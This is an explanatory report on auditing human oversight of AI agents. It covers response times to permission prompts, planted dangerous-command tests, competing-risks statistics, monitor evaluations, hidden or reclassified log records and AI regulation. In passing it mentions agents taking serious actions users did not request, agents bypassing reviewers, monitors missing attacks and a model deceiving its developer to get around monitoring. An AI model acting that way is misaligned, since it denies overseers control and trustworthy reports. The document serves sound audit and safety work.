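Reading speed gives a rough check on whether a review could have been thorough. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read about 20 words in five seconds. If a request comes with a 500-word explanation and the reviewer approves it in five seconds, they didn't read the explanation. That may be fine for a familiar command, so a very short time is a reason to look at the case but doesn't prove a mistake. A long elapsed time doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful either, because the user who left a prompt for 840 minutes may have looked at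 it for three seconds in the morning.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives evidence on how well people review permission prompts. The company announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans, partly because users approved 97% of permission prompts. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

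The contrast suggests that people think harder about plans, but plans also give them more to disagree with. A high approval rate alone can't show that reviewers are careless, because most prompts are probably harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous, and reviewers catch one of those 10 and approve 97% of all prompts. If they caught all 10 and otherwise behaved the same, the approval rate would fall only to 96.91%.

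To measure detection directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

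Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the results follow from these numbers:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the automated check could stop a command, 943 commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, only six more than with the check alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those that it allowed. Because people did worse on the commands that the check missed, it would be wrong to multiply the two miss rates as if the errors were independent.

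Chance can't explain the low human score, since the 95% interval around 13.6% extends only about two percentage points each way. A bigger concern is that the testers may not resemble users at work. They had no project of their own to protect, which could have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The score also comes from "clearly dangerous" commands, and subtler ones might be harder for both people and software.

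The 89% figure warrants more caution than its large sample suggests. The announcement doesn't state how many different commands the researchers used. If they used 20, the result would depend heavily on whether the check recognised those 20, however many testers saw them. The trial also doesn't show how often the check blocked harmless commands, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

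Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is an obvious explanation, but part of the decline may arise because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach 50 of them. The announcement doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't state whether the researchers randomized the position of the dangerous prompt or whether all sessions had the same number of prompts.

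Anthropic found a difference in ordinary use as well. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, and the denominator is flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag a larger share of harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage will be lower even if serious harm is equally common across all sessions in both modes.

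The results of Anthropic's trial don't include decision times, so they can't show whether testers who took longer caught more dangerous commands. A company could find out by recording how long reviewers spend on planted test cases, for which it knows the right answer, and treating correct refusals and wrong approvals as competing events. For the dangerous commands in the trial, the cumulative incidence of correct refusals would level off at 13.6%, however fast the testers were. Because that is below 50%, a correct refusal would have no median time.

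## How can two teams, periods or AI systems be compared?

Suppose reviewers answer waiting requests at a constant rate of 0.05 per minute in both May and June, with a 60-minute timer. Users withdraw waiting requests at a rate of 0.01 per minute in May. In June they are less patient, and the rate rises to 0.05. If the answer rate is $a$, the withdrawal rate is $w$ and the timer lasts $c$ minutes, the share that reviewers answer is

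$$\frac{a}{a+w}\left(1 - e^{-(a+w)c}\right)$$

| | May | June |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answered | 81% | 50% |
| Withdrawn | 16% | 50% |
| Expired | 3% | 0.2% |
| Mean response time among answered requests | 15.0 minutes | 9.9 minutes |

The reviewers worked at the same pace in both months. The mean response time fell in June because users withdrew many of the requests that would have been answered slowly. A dashboard would show responses becoming a third faster, while the lower answered share would make it look as if the team could no longer keep up.

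The cause-specific hazard of an answer, the rate at which reviewers answer requests that are still waiting, was the same in both months. When this rate is constant throughout the wait, an analyst can estimate it by dividing the number of answers by the total time that all requests spent waiting. With 1,000 requests a month, May would have about 811 answers in 16,211 minutes of waiting, and June would have 499 in 9,975 minutes. The estimate for each month is 0.05 answers per minute of waiting.

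Real rates usually change during the wait. The *Cox model* allows for this by assuming only that the hazard in one group is a constant multiple of the hazard in the other:

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

Here $x$ is 0 for May and 1 for June, $h_0(t)$ can have any shape, and $e^\beta$ is the *hazard ratio*. The ratio is 1 for answers and 5 for withdrawals. An analyst can add other characteristics, such as a request's risk score, to compare similar requests.

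To fit the model for answers, the analyst treats withdrawals and expiries as censored. Doing this with Kaplan-Meier gave shares that were too high, but it is valid here. Wang and Du (2026) explain in *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* that a cause-specific hazard describes only the cases still waiting, so estimating it doesn't require withdrawals to be independent of answers.

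Independence matters again if the analyst wants to conclude something about the reviewers. Wang and Du derive a formula for cases where the two waiting times are linked. Let $a$ now be the answer rate if nobody withdrew anything, and $w$ the withdrawal rate if nobody answered. The observed answer rate is

$$a^{\alpha}\left(a^{\alpha} + w^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

where $\alpha = 1$ means no link and larger values mean a stronger one. With $\alpha = 2$, a strong link, raising $w$ from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers the observed answer rate from 0.049 to 0.035 per minute. The reviewers would have taken just as long over every request, but their hazard ratio would be 0.72. The requests that users withdraw early are mostly ones that reviewers would also have answered early, so the slow ones make up more of the queue.

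### Pace and probability

The *Fine-Gray model* compares the chance that a request gets an answer at all. It uses the *subdistribution hazard*, which keeps withdrawn and expired requests in the at-risk set even though nobody can answer them any more. If $F(t)$ is the cumulative incidence of answers, this hazard is

$$h^*(t) = \frac{F'(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

The denominator includes every unanswered request, even withdrawn ones. Many requests were withdrawn in June, so the hazard is lower than in May.

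The ratio of June's subdistribution hazard to May's starts at 1, drops to 0.61 by minute 10 and reaches 0.17 by minute 30. The Fine-Gray model assumes a constant ratio, so it would average these values, giving about 0.51 if the two months had equal numbers of requests. That correctly indicates that fewer requests get an answer in June, but it isn't the ratio of the answered shares (0.62), and it doesn't mean that reviewers work at half the speed. *Clarifying the interpretation of subdistribution hazard ratios in competing-risk analyses* (2026) recommends using the ratio only to show the direction of a difference and reporting the cumulative incidence at fixed times to show its size.

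*Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) reports the same pattern in patients with heart failure. Having cancer made little difference to the rate of cardiac death among patients who were still alive (cause-specific hazard ratio 0.96). The subdistribution hazard ratio was lower, at 0.82, because patients who die of cancer can't later die of heart disease, not because cancer protects the heart.

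This is why some statisticians object to using the Fine-Gray model to study causes. Paul Allison, writing for Statistical Horizons, calls it invalid for causal inference and recommends cause-specific hazards instead. The objection is right if a manager wants to know whether training made reviewers faster. But if the manager wants to know whether users are more likely to get an answer, the withdrawals are part of the result, even if training didn't affect them.

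Reporting both kinds of hazard lets a reader see where a difference comes from. *A competing risks analysis should report results on all cause-specific hazards* (Latouche, Allignol and colleagues, 2013) compares two ways of preparing leukaemia patients for a transplant. The gentler method had 1.56 times the rate of relapse but half the rate of death from the treatment itself. The subdistribution hazard ratio for relapse was higher, at 1.83, because more patients survived the treatment and so could relapse later. A reader given only the 1.83 could not separate the effect of the higher relapse rate from the effect of the lower death rate.

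Latouche and colleagues recommend labelling each ratio clearly, since papers often use "hazard ratio" for both. They also recommend plotting the cumulative incidence of every ending and checking whether each ratio is constant over time. In their own data, the cause-specific ratio for death from the treatment changed over time, so they interpreted its value of 0.50 as an average effect.

The two models give nearly the same ratios when competing events are rare. Wang and Du analysed a diabetes trial in which about 1% of patients a year died of causes unrelated to the heart or blood vessels, and the ratios differed by no more than 0.01. They warn against treating this agreement as evidence that a result is robust, because the models estimate different quantities. The ratios are unlikely to agree in a queue where users withdraw 16% or 50% of requests.

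### Testing for a difference

The *log-rank test* checks whether two groups have the same hazard. For each time an answer came, it calculates the number of answers expected in one group if every request still waiting, in either group, were equally likely to get one. It then adds up these expected numbers and compares the total with the number of answers that group received.

In the ten-request log, suppose again that A, B, D, E and H asked to change a test copy, and the other five asked to change a live system. Just before the answers at minutes 2, 4, 10 and 20, the test-copy requests made up 5 of 10, 4 of 9, 3 of 7 and 1 of 5 of those waiting. The expected number of answers in that group is

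$$\frac{5}{10} + \frac{4}{9} + \frac{3}{7} + \frac{1}{5} = 1.57$$

Reviewers answered three. When answers come one at a time, the variance is the sum of $p(1-p)$ over these fractions $p$, which is 0.90. The excess of 1.43 answers is therefore 1.5 standard deviations. By the usual approximation, which is rough for four answers, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time, so the log doesn't show that reviewers treat the two kinds of request differently.

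*Composite end points and competing risks analysis* (2024) describes Gray's test, which adapts the log-rank test to compare cumulative incidence. With 1,000 requests a month, Gray's test would almost certainly find a difference between May and June in the share answered. A log-rank test on answers would find one only by chance, and both results would be correct. *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality* (2010) recommends log-rank tests for each type of event, with cumulative incidence curves alongside them.

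Both tests can miss large differences when the curves cross. Suppose two teams each receive 400 requests and the analyst follows each request for an hour.

| | Team A | Team B | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answered within 10 minutes | 50% | 20% | A ahead by 30 points | 24 to 36 |
| Answered within 60 minutes | 60% | 85% | B ahead by 25 points | 19 to 31 |

If a test adds up differences over the whole hour, A's early lead could cancel B's later one. Comparing A and B at a fixed time avoids this. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If some requests are still open, those two standard errors can come from the Aalen-Johansen estimator.

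Team A is better at catching an agent that is about to do damage within minutes, and team B is better if agents can wait safely but need a decision eventually. The company should choose the time that matters before looking at the results, because otherwise each team could pick the time at which it looked best.

### Different requests

A fair comparison also needs similar requests. Suppose urgent requests take 5 minutes to answer and routine ones take 50. If the urgent share rises from 50% to 80%, the mean falls from

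$$0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 50 = 27.5 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 50 = 14 \text{ minutes}$$

although nobody works any faster. Even if reviewers became 20% slower at both kinds, taking 6 and 60 minutes, the new mean would be only 16.8 minutes.

*Standardisation* removes the effect of the mix by applying the same weights to both periods. With half the weight on each kind of request, the mean stays at 27.5 minutes if the reviewers' speed doesn't change, and rises to 33 if they become 20% slower. For cumulative incidence, the analyst can estimate a curve for each kind of request and average the curves with fixed weights:

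$$F_{\text{std}}(t) = \sum_k w_k F_k(t)$$

Standardising by urgency works only if the labels mean the same thing in both periods. Suppose the company starts labelling some 20-minute routine requests as urgent. They are slower than the average urgent request and faster than the average routine one, so moving them raises both averages. A standardised mean would show slower service even though every request took as long as before.

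Average review times are especially likely to mislead when comparing AI systems, because each system determines which requests reach reviewers. Suppose an old agent sends 900 trivial requests that take 1 minute each and 100 hard ones that take 30 minutes each. The average is 3.9 minutes. A new agent handles the trivial cases correctly and sends only the 100 hard ones, so the average rises to 30 minutes. Reviewers now spend 3,000 minutes in total instead of 3,900, yet the new agent appears to have made them almost eight times slower.

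If the two agents do the same set of tasks, an analyst can compare the total time each task spent waiting for people. If they do different tasks, adjusting for action type or risk score will help, but scores that the agents produce themselves may not mean the same thing for both.

### What Alibaba randomised

Random assignment accounts for differences between groups whether or not the log records them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report an experiment with 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in August 2024. For 17 days, roughly half the workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard customer problems, while also dealing with other customers themselves. The rest handled every chat without the agent.

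The researchers compared how each group's results changed after the agent was introduced. For chats that the agent was eligible to handle, average duration fell by about 15%, and customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Because workers were randomly chosen to have the agent, it is reasonable to attribute these changes to the new system, including its human supervisors.

The evidence on whether problems were resolved is weaker. The share of customers who came back within seven days about the same issue rose by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent did not materially affect whether problems were resolved, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2, and the rise was significant when they repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day.

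The agent also affected chats it didn't handle. Workers who supervised it spent less time away from their own chats, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. If Alibaba had randomised chats instead of workers, each worker would have had chats in both groups, so the comparison group would have benefited too. A company that tests two monitors on the same review team has a similar problem, because a large number of alerts from one monitor delays answers to the other's.

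Wang and colleagues then compared different kinds of escalation. An algorithm sent chats to a person if the agent couldn't handle the request ("technical") or if the customer seemed frustrated ("emotional"). Workers could also step in on their own initiative. The researchers used twelve characteristics to match each chat to a similar one from the comparison group.

| Type of chat | Number | Change in duration | Change in rating |
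|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +21% | -0.01 |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +50% | -0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 | +10% | -0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | -48% | -0.86 |

(The paper reads its coefficients for the logarithm of duration directly as percentages, which gives a 64.6% reduction for chats with no escalation. The correct conversion is $1 - e^{-0.646}$, or 48%.)

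Nobody randomised the type of escalation. Chats are in the emotional group because the customer became frustrated, but the researchers didn't select the matched chats for frustration. Some of the frustrated customers would have given a human worker a low rating too. Matching on what was known at the start of the chat can't remove this difference, because the grouping depends on what happened during it.

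Wang and colleagues also argue that people who took over emotional chats made less effort, partly because they accounted for 43% of the exchanges, compared with 65% in technical escalations. However, the number of exchanges after the takeover was similar, at 5.1 and 5.5. The percentage was lower mainly because the agent had talked to the customer for longer before the takeover. The lower number of messages, 8.9 compared with 10.0, is better evidence, but it could also reflect customers who no longer wanted to talk.

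The paper concludes that early intervention is essential for keeping workers engaged. This is plausible, but an experiment could test it directly by randomly varying how much frustration triggers an escalation. The analyst would compare all chats across the settings, including those that never escalated.

### Requests that reached a senior reviewer

Grouping requests by something that happens later can make average waits differ between groups even when all reviewers answer at the same rate. Suppose reviewers answer requests at a constant rate of 0.05 per minute and there is no timer. Any request still waiting after 30 minutes goes to a senior reviewer, who answers at the same rate. Of 1,000 requests, about 777 get an answer within 30 minutes, after 11.4 minutes on average. The other 223 go to the senior reviewer and wait an average of 50 minutes in total.

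Every request in the senior group had to wait 30 minutes before joining it, so the group's longer waits don't show that senior reviewers are slow or that referring a request delays it. Epidemiologists call this problem *immortal time bias*, because patients who receive a treatment late must have survived until then. It would also make referral seem to prevent withdrawals, since users cannot have withdrawn a referred request during its first 30 minutes.

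The remedy is to let each request change groups when it is referred. All 1,000 requests start in the ordinary group, and the 223 referred requests enter the senior group at minute 30 through delayed entry. The ordinary group then has 777 answers in about 15,540 minutes of waiting, and the senior group has 223 in about 4,460. Both groups have a rate of 0.05 answers per minute of waiting.

In another method, *landmark analysis*, the analyst chooses a time (the landmark), such as minute 20, and keeps only the requests still waiting then. The analyst groups these requests by whether a senior reviewer already has them and measures their waits from the landmark. This method needs a log in which referrals happen at different times, and it ignores referrals made after the landmark. People tend to refer difficult requests, and neither method corrects for this.

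The same bias probably affects the durations in the Alibaba experiment. Emotional escalations tended to come late in a chat, so that group could have included few short chats. Some of the 50% increase in duration would therefore have appeared even if the takeovers had no effect.

### A thousand requests from twenty reviewers

Requests handled by the same person tend to have similar outcomes, so they provide less information than the same number of independent requests. If $n$ requests come equally from reviewers who each handle $m$ of them, the effective number is

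$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two requests with the same reviewer. Suppose 20 reviewers handle 50 requests each and $\rho$ is 0.1. The denominator is 5.9, so 1,000 records carry as much information about the average as roughly 169 independent ones. An analyst who ignores this will report standard errors that are less than half the correct size.

Collecting more requests from the same reviewers helps very little. With 100 requests each, the 2,000 records would be equivalent to 183 independent ones, and this effective sample size could never exceed 200 however many requests were added. Doubling the number of reviewers, with 50 requests each, would raise the effective sample size to about 339.

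Wang and colleagues allowed for this by calculating standard errors at the worker level. The standard version of that method works well with 647 workers but can still give intervals that are too narrow with 20 workers. For a small team, calculating one figure per reviewer and comparing those figures is often safer.

Having the same reviewers handle requests from both AI systems can also make a comparison more precise. If ten reviewers handle requests from one system and ten others handle requests from the other, differences between people add to the uncertainty. Much of that variation cancels out if all 20 handle equal numbers of requests from each system. In this example, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 60% smaller, provided that the difference between systems is the same for every reviewer.

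Requests also cluster by time period. A software failure or a holiday can delay every request in a week, so a comparison of one week before a change with one week after it has only two clusters, however many requests each week contains.

### Why a real improvement may not show

Companies that run online services have long used the mean time to recovery (MTTR), which is the average time it takes to fix an incident. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, used simulations to test whether this average can reveal an improvement. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running.)

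The simulations used incidents from three companies and shortened some of them by 10%, as if the company had bought a product that always worked. They compared the average incident duration with and without the product. *Measuring Changes in Breach Rates* (Benninghoff, 2024) quotes the results, and slides published by USENIX, a computing association, give the number of incidents.

| | Incidents in the data | Average failed to improve | Average improved by at least 15 minutes |
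|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Company A | 798 | 38% of runs | 49% of runs |
| Company B | 350 | 40% of runs | 50% of runs |
| Company C | 2,186 | 20% of runs | 64% of runs |

At company A, a manager who relied on the average would, more than a third of the time, have rejected a product that worked. If the simulated differences followed a bell curve, the 38% implies a standard error of about a third of the mean, which is easily large enough to hide a 10% improvement. The 15-minute column is also misleading as evidence of success, because a chance difference can be much larger than the true one.

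In *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash repeated the exercise with public incident reports. Only a company with thousands of incidents came close to a clear result, and even its average sometimes moved the wrong way.

This happens because a few very long incidents dominate the average. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) contrasts a distribution that clusters around 15 minutes with one that peaks at 1 minute and has a long tail. In the second, the sample mean depends heavily on whether the sample includes a rare, enormous value.

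Let $v$ be the standard deviation divided by the mean. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in the mean at the usual 5% significance level, each period needs roughly

$$\frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times v^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570\,v^2$$

independent requests. If requests close at a constant rate, $v$ is 1 and about 1,570 are enough. If $v$ is 3, the number rises to about 14,000. Clustering increases it further: with 50 requests per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, even the first figure becomes about 9,300.

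The mean determines the total time lost, however lopsided the distribution, so Nash goes too far in concluding that "the mean is meaningless" for data like these. Nash recommends studying individual incidents in depth. The mean is hard to estimate precisely, but less so for escalations with a 60-minute timer, which caps every wait, than for approvals that can stay open for months.

The share of requests answered within a fixed time limit is less sensitive to extreme waits, because a request that takes a month counts the same as one that just misses the limit. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% still takes about 1,560 independent requests in each period, but a few very long waits can't increase that number.

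Rare failures are even harder to compare. Benninghoff simulated a large firm that had about one data breach every three years and then reduced its risk by a quarter. The firm had fewer breaches in the next five years than in the previous five in only 48% of simulations, and more in 29%. Benninghoff suggests pooling results from many firms, because one firm won't have enough breaches to show whether its security has improved.

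## What records and estimates should an auditor ask for?

Analysts can pool results from many companies only if they keep comparable records. An auditor should therefore ask for the log, with one row per escalation, and recalculate the figures instead of relying on a dashboard.

### The minimum record

| Part of the record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Identity | A number for the request, a shared number for repeated requests about the same decision, the agent's run, the proposed action and its target |
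| Configuration | The versions of the model and its surrounding software, and the agent's permissions |
| Times | The risky act (if any), detection, request, notification, first opening, acknowledgement, each pause, decision, effect and closure |
| Rules in force | The timer length and default action when the request began |
| Ending | Answered (approved, edited or refused), expired, withdrawn (with the reason) or open |
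| Priority | The original level and the time of each change |
| Reviewers | A code for each person who held the request, with handover times |
| Staffing | The rota, fixed in advance |
| Extraction | The reporting period, data cut and time zone |

The staffing and extraction details apply to the whole log, so a company needs to store them only once. Each row should include the timer length and default action because companies change these settings.

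The configuration matters because a new model or a wider set of permissions can change which requests an agent makes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that any claim about an agent's reliability should lapse after a material change to its model, tools or credentials. An auditor who knows which version made each request can at least avoid combining data from two systems in one curve.

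The software should add a new entry whenever something changes, and never overwrite an old one. The auditor can then reconstruct the log as it stood on any earlier date and check a figure the company published at the time. Every entry should use the same time zone, without seasonal clock changes. Otherwise, on the night the clocks go back an hour, a request made at 1:50 and answered 20 minutes later will appear to have taken minus 40 minutes.

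The log also needs rows for requests that never reach a person, such as those that Overslash drops to make room for newer ones. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a similar loss in systems where AI monitors read transcripts of agents' work afterwards. A monitor may flag a transcript, but a later filter can discard it before a reviewer sees it. The row for such a case should have no notification time and give the reason nobody saw it. If software made the decision, the row should have its own label, such as "settled by software", so that nobody counts it as a human answer. Without these rows, a company could improve its human response figures just by filtering out more requests.

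### Matching the estimate to the question

| Audit question | Estimate | Data needed | Main assumption | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do requests end, and how soon? | Aalen-Johansen cumulative incidence | Start, closure, ending, data cut | Open requests resemble others that waited as long | The endings add up to more than 100% |
| How long would answers take if nobody withdrew a request? | Kaplan-Meier curve with Peterson's bounds | The same, plus reasons for withdrawal | Withdrawals are unrelated to how long an answer would take | Users withdraw a large share of requests |
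| How long do requests stay in the queue, up to a limit? | Restricted mean | Start, closure, data cut, chosen limit | Open requests resemble others that waited as long | The company gives an average without its limit |
| Have reviewers become faster? | Cause-specific hazard ratio | Start, closure, ending, priority | Requests and reasons for withdrawal are comparable | Withdrawals rose as the average response time fell |
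| How many recent failures has nobody found yet? | Chain ladder | Dates of failure and discovery | Delays in discovery haven't changed | A large search took place during the period |
| How well do reviewers judge dangerous requests? | Share of planted tests judged correctly | Test requests with known answers | The tests resemble real cases | Every test follows one template |
| How high could the expiry rate be if the log has no expiries? | Exact upper limit | Requests old enough to have expired, grouped by reviewer | Requests are independent | Two or three people handled everything |

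The waiting-time estimates also need delayed entry for requests already open when the period began, and Turnbull's method if the log contains only the times of periodic checks.

### A one-page report

An outsider who can't see the log should at least get a page of figures like the example below. The example is invented. It multiplies the counts in the ten-request log by 100 and replaces minutes with hours, so the timer lasts 60 hours. Twenty reviewers each received 50 requests.

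| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Reporting period | One week, by date of request |
| Data cut | End of that week |
| Requests sent to reviewers | 1,000 |
| Requests settled by software | 2,400 |
| Timer and default action | 60 hours, then denial |
| Open at the data cut | 200, of which 100 had waited 15 hours and 100 had waited 40 |

| Hours since request | Answered | Withdrawn | Expired | Still waiting | Number at risk afterwards |
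|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 30% (23–37) | 10% (5–15) | 0% | 60% | 600 |
| 30 | 42% (34–50) | 22% (15–29) | 0% | 36% | 300 |
| 60 | 42% (34–50) | 22% (15–29) | 36% (28–44) | 0% | 0 |

| Priority | Requests | Answered within 30 hours | Withdrawn within 30 hours | Still waiting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High (live system) | 500 | 20% (14–26) | 40% | 40% |
| Ordinary (test copy) | 500 | 60% (52–68) | 0% | 40% |

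The brackets contain 95% intervals that assume a correlation of 0.1 between requests with the same reviewer. Treating all 1,000 requests as independent would have given an interval of 39% to 45% for the 42%, which is far too narrow.

The results by priority change the picture most. Reviewers answered 42% of all requests within 30 hours but only 20% of those that concerned a live system. (The average of 20% and 60% is 40%, not 42%, because the separate estimates use each group's own history to judge what will happen to its open requests.)

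The ages of the open requests are the only figures on the page that show who is waiting now. If 50 requests had been open for longer than the 60-hour timer, the auditor would know that the timer had failed or that someone had switched it off.

### What small numbers allow

A small company may report that none of its requests expired. The $3/n$ rule for samples with no problems gives a rough upper limit on the true expiry rate. The exact limit at 95% confidence, for $n$ independent requests, is

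$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of 50 requests expired, the upper limit on the expiry rate is 5.8%, so the record is compatible with a rate of more than one in 20. With no expiries, the limit is 26% for ten requests and 0.3% for 1,000. A single expiry among the 50 would raise the limit to 9.1%.

Statistical software often gives a two-sided interval instead, with an upper end of 7.1% when none of 50 requests expired. Either figure is acceptable if the company states which one it used.

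All 50 requests must have had time to expire. If the timer lasts seven days, the auditor should count only requests more than a week old, because newer ones provide little reassurance.

Independence is harder to check. If five reviewers handled ten requests each and the correlation between outcomes for the same reviewer was 0.1, the 50 requests would provide about as much information as 26 independent ones, and the limit would rise to roughly 11%. The auditor can't estimate the correlation from a log with no expiries, since every reviewer has the same rate of zero, and has to take a value from another period or a similar team.

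### Finding deleted and reclassified records

Even the right estimator gives a wrong answer if someone has removed the inconvenient rows. Several comparisons can expose this:

- If the software numbers requests in order, a gap may mean that someone deleted a row. Databases also skip numbers for harmless reasons, such as a failed attempt to save a record.
- The balancing sum that NHS England uses to find unreported removals should come to zero. An auditor should repeat it for each priority level, because a request that someone has relabelled will be missing from one level and surplus in another.
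- Every request in an earlier extract should also be in the latest one, and only open requests should have a new ending. If an old extract had 40 expiries and 15 of those requests are now "withdrawn", someone has reclassified them.
- An expired request should have waited exactly as long as its timer. A burst of withdrawals just before the deadline suggests that people or software are cancelling requests to keep them out of the expiry rate.
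- Each completed action that needed permission should match an approval. An unmatched action means either that the agent went around the reviewer or that the approval is missing.
- An approval under a person's name, a fraction of a second after notification, probably came from software.

A separate source can show how many rows are missing. Suppose the company's messaging provider has records of 200 alerts and the auditor finds only 190 of those requests in the log. The log then seems to be missing about 5% of requests. If it has 1,000 rows, the true number is about

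$$\frac{1{,}000}{190/200} \approx 1{,}053$$

This assumes that requests with an alert are as likely to be missing as those without one. Requests that never triggered an alert may be much easier to lose, so the true number could be higher.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed the January incident because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization. Comparing the transcripts searched with an independent list of test runs might have exposed the omission earlier.

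### Planted test escalations

In a planted test, the auditor puts a request with a known right answer into the real queue and makes sure that nothing harmful happens if a reviewer approves it. Anthropic used this method in its trial with 1,053 testers. The auditor also knows when each test began, so they can measure response times without relying on the company's clock. They can also check whether the log is complete by counting how many of the planted requests it contains, such as 28 out of 30.

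The detection rate depends on the stage at which detection is measured. Suppose an auditor creates 200 transcripts of agents misbehaving. The monitor flags 180, later filters pass 120 of those to reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 90 as serious. The company could report a detection rate of 90%, although people recognised only 45% of the transcripts as serious.

GovAI criticises current reporting for this reason. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag such synthetic attacks but not how many of them reach human review. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of attacks that reach a reviewer, the share of those that reviewers treat as serious, and the delay before detection.

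An average delay would have the same flaw as an average response time, because it leaves out attacks that nobody detects. A company should instead report the share of all planted attacks detected within an hour, a day and a week.

GovAI also asks for tests that resemble real attacks, which is hard to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one AI monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. Results for human reviewers probably also depend on the choice of tests. A perfect score on a few tests is weak evidence, because a team that catches all 20 planted requests could still miss up to 14% of similar ones.

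The tests can also change how reviewers behave. If dangerous requests are normally very rare, adding 100 of them may make reviewers more suspicious than usual, so the tests would overstate how well reviewers perform at other times. If reviewers learn to recognise the tests, they may be careful only with those. The auditor should vary the wording, spread the tests across nights and weekends, and mark them in a field that reviewers can't see, so that the analyst can keep them out of the ordinary figures.

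### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 don't require statistics on how long people take to respond to AI systems, but both impose duties that affect what an auditor can find.

The AI Act's main rules on logs and human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or controls safety in transport. An agent that edits code inside a software company would usually fall outside these categories.

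Under Article 12 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Companies that supply or use such systems must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding their output or stopping them. The most specific logging rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The logs of these systems must include the start and end of each use and identify the people who verified the results. Even this rule doesn't require a company to calculate how long verification took.

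The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs may also be too short. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident, and a company that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the relevant one by then.

As of December 2026, most of these duties are not yet in force. The EU amended the Act in May, and according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that standards bodies missed their deadlines for writing the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, so later standards could still specify oversight measures in more detail. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, is sceptical of the amendments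 and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time.

Article 73 generally requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under a separate duty in force since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay".

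SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An expired approval request wouldn't by itself count as such an incident, but a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring could, if this happened outside a test and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

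These deadlines start when a company learns of the problem, so a company that detects it late can still meet them. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the invented murder tip nine days after discovering it. The tip was 81 days old, but Anthropic would still have met a 15-day deadline if one had applied.

California may soon ask for more. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September the governor told state agencies to develop safety regulations, two years after he vetoed a tougher bill. According to Moses, the order sought recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies and wider incident reporting. On 18 November the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*,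 2026). Two other California laws deal with auditors, but neither requires developers to have an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029.

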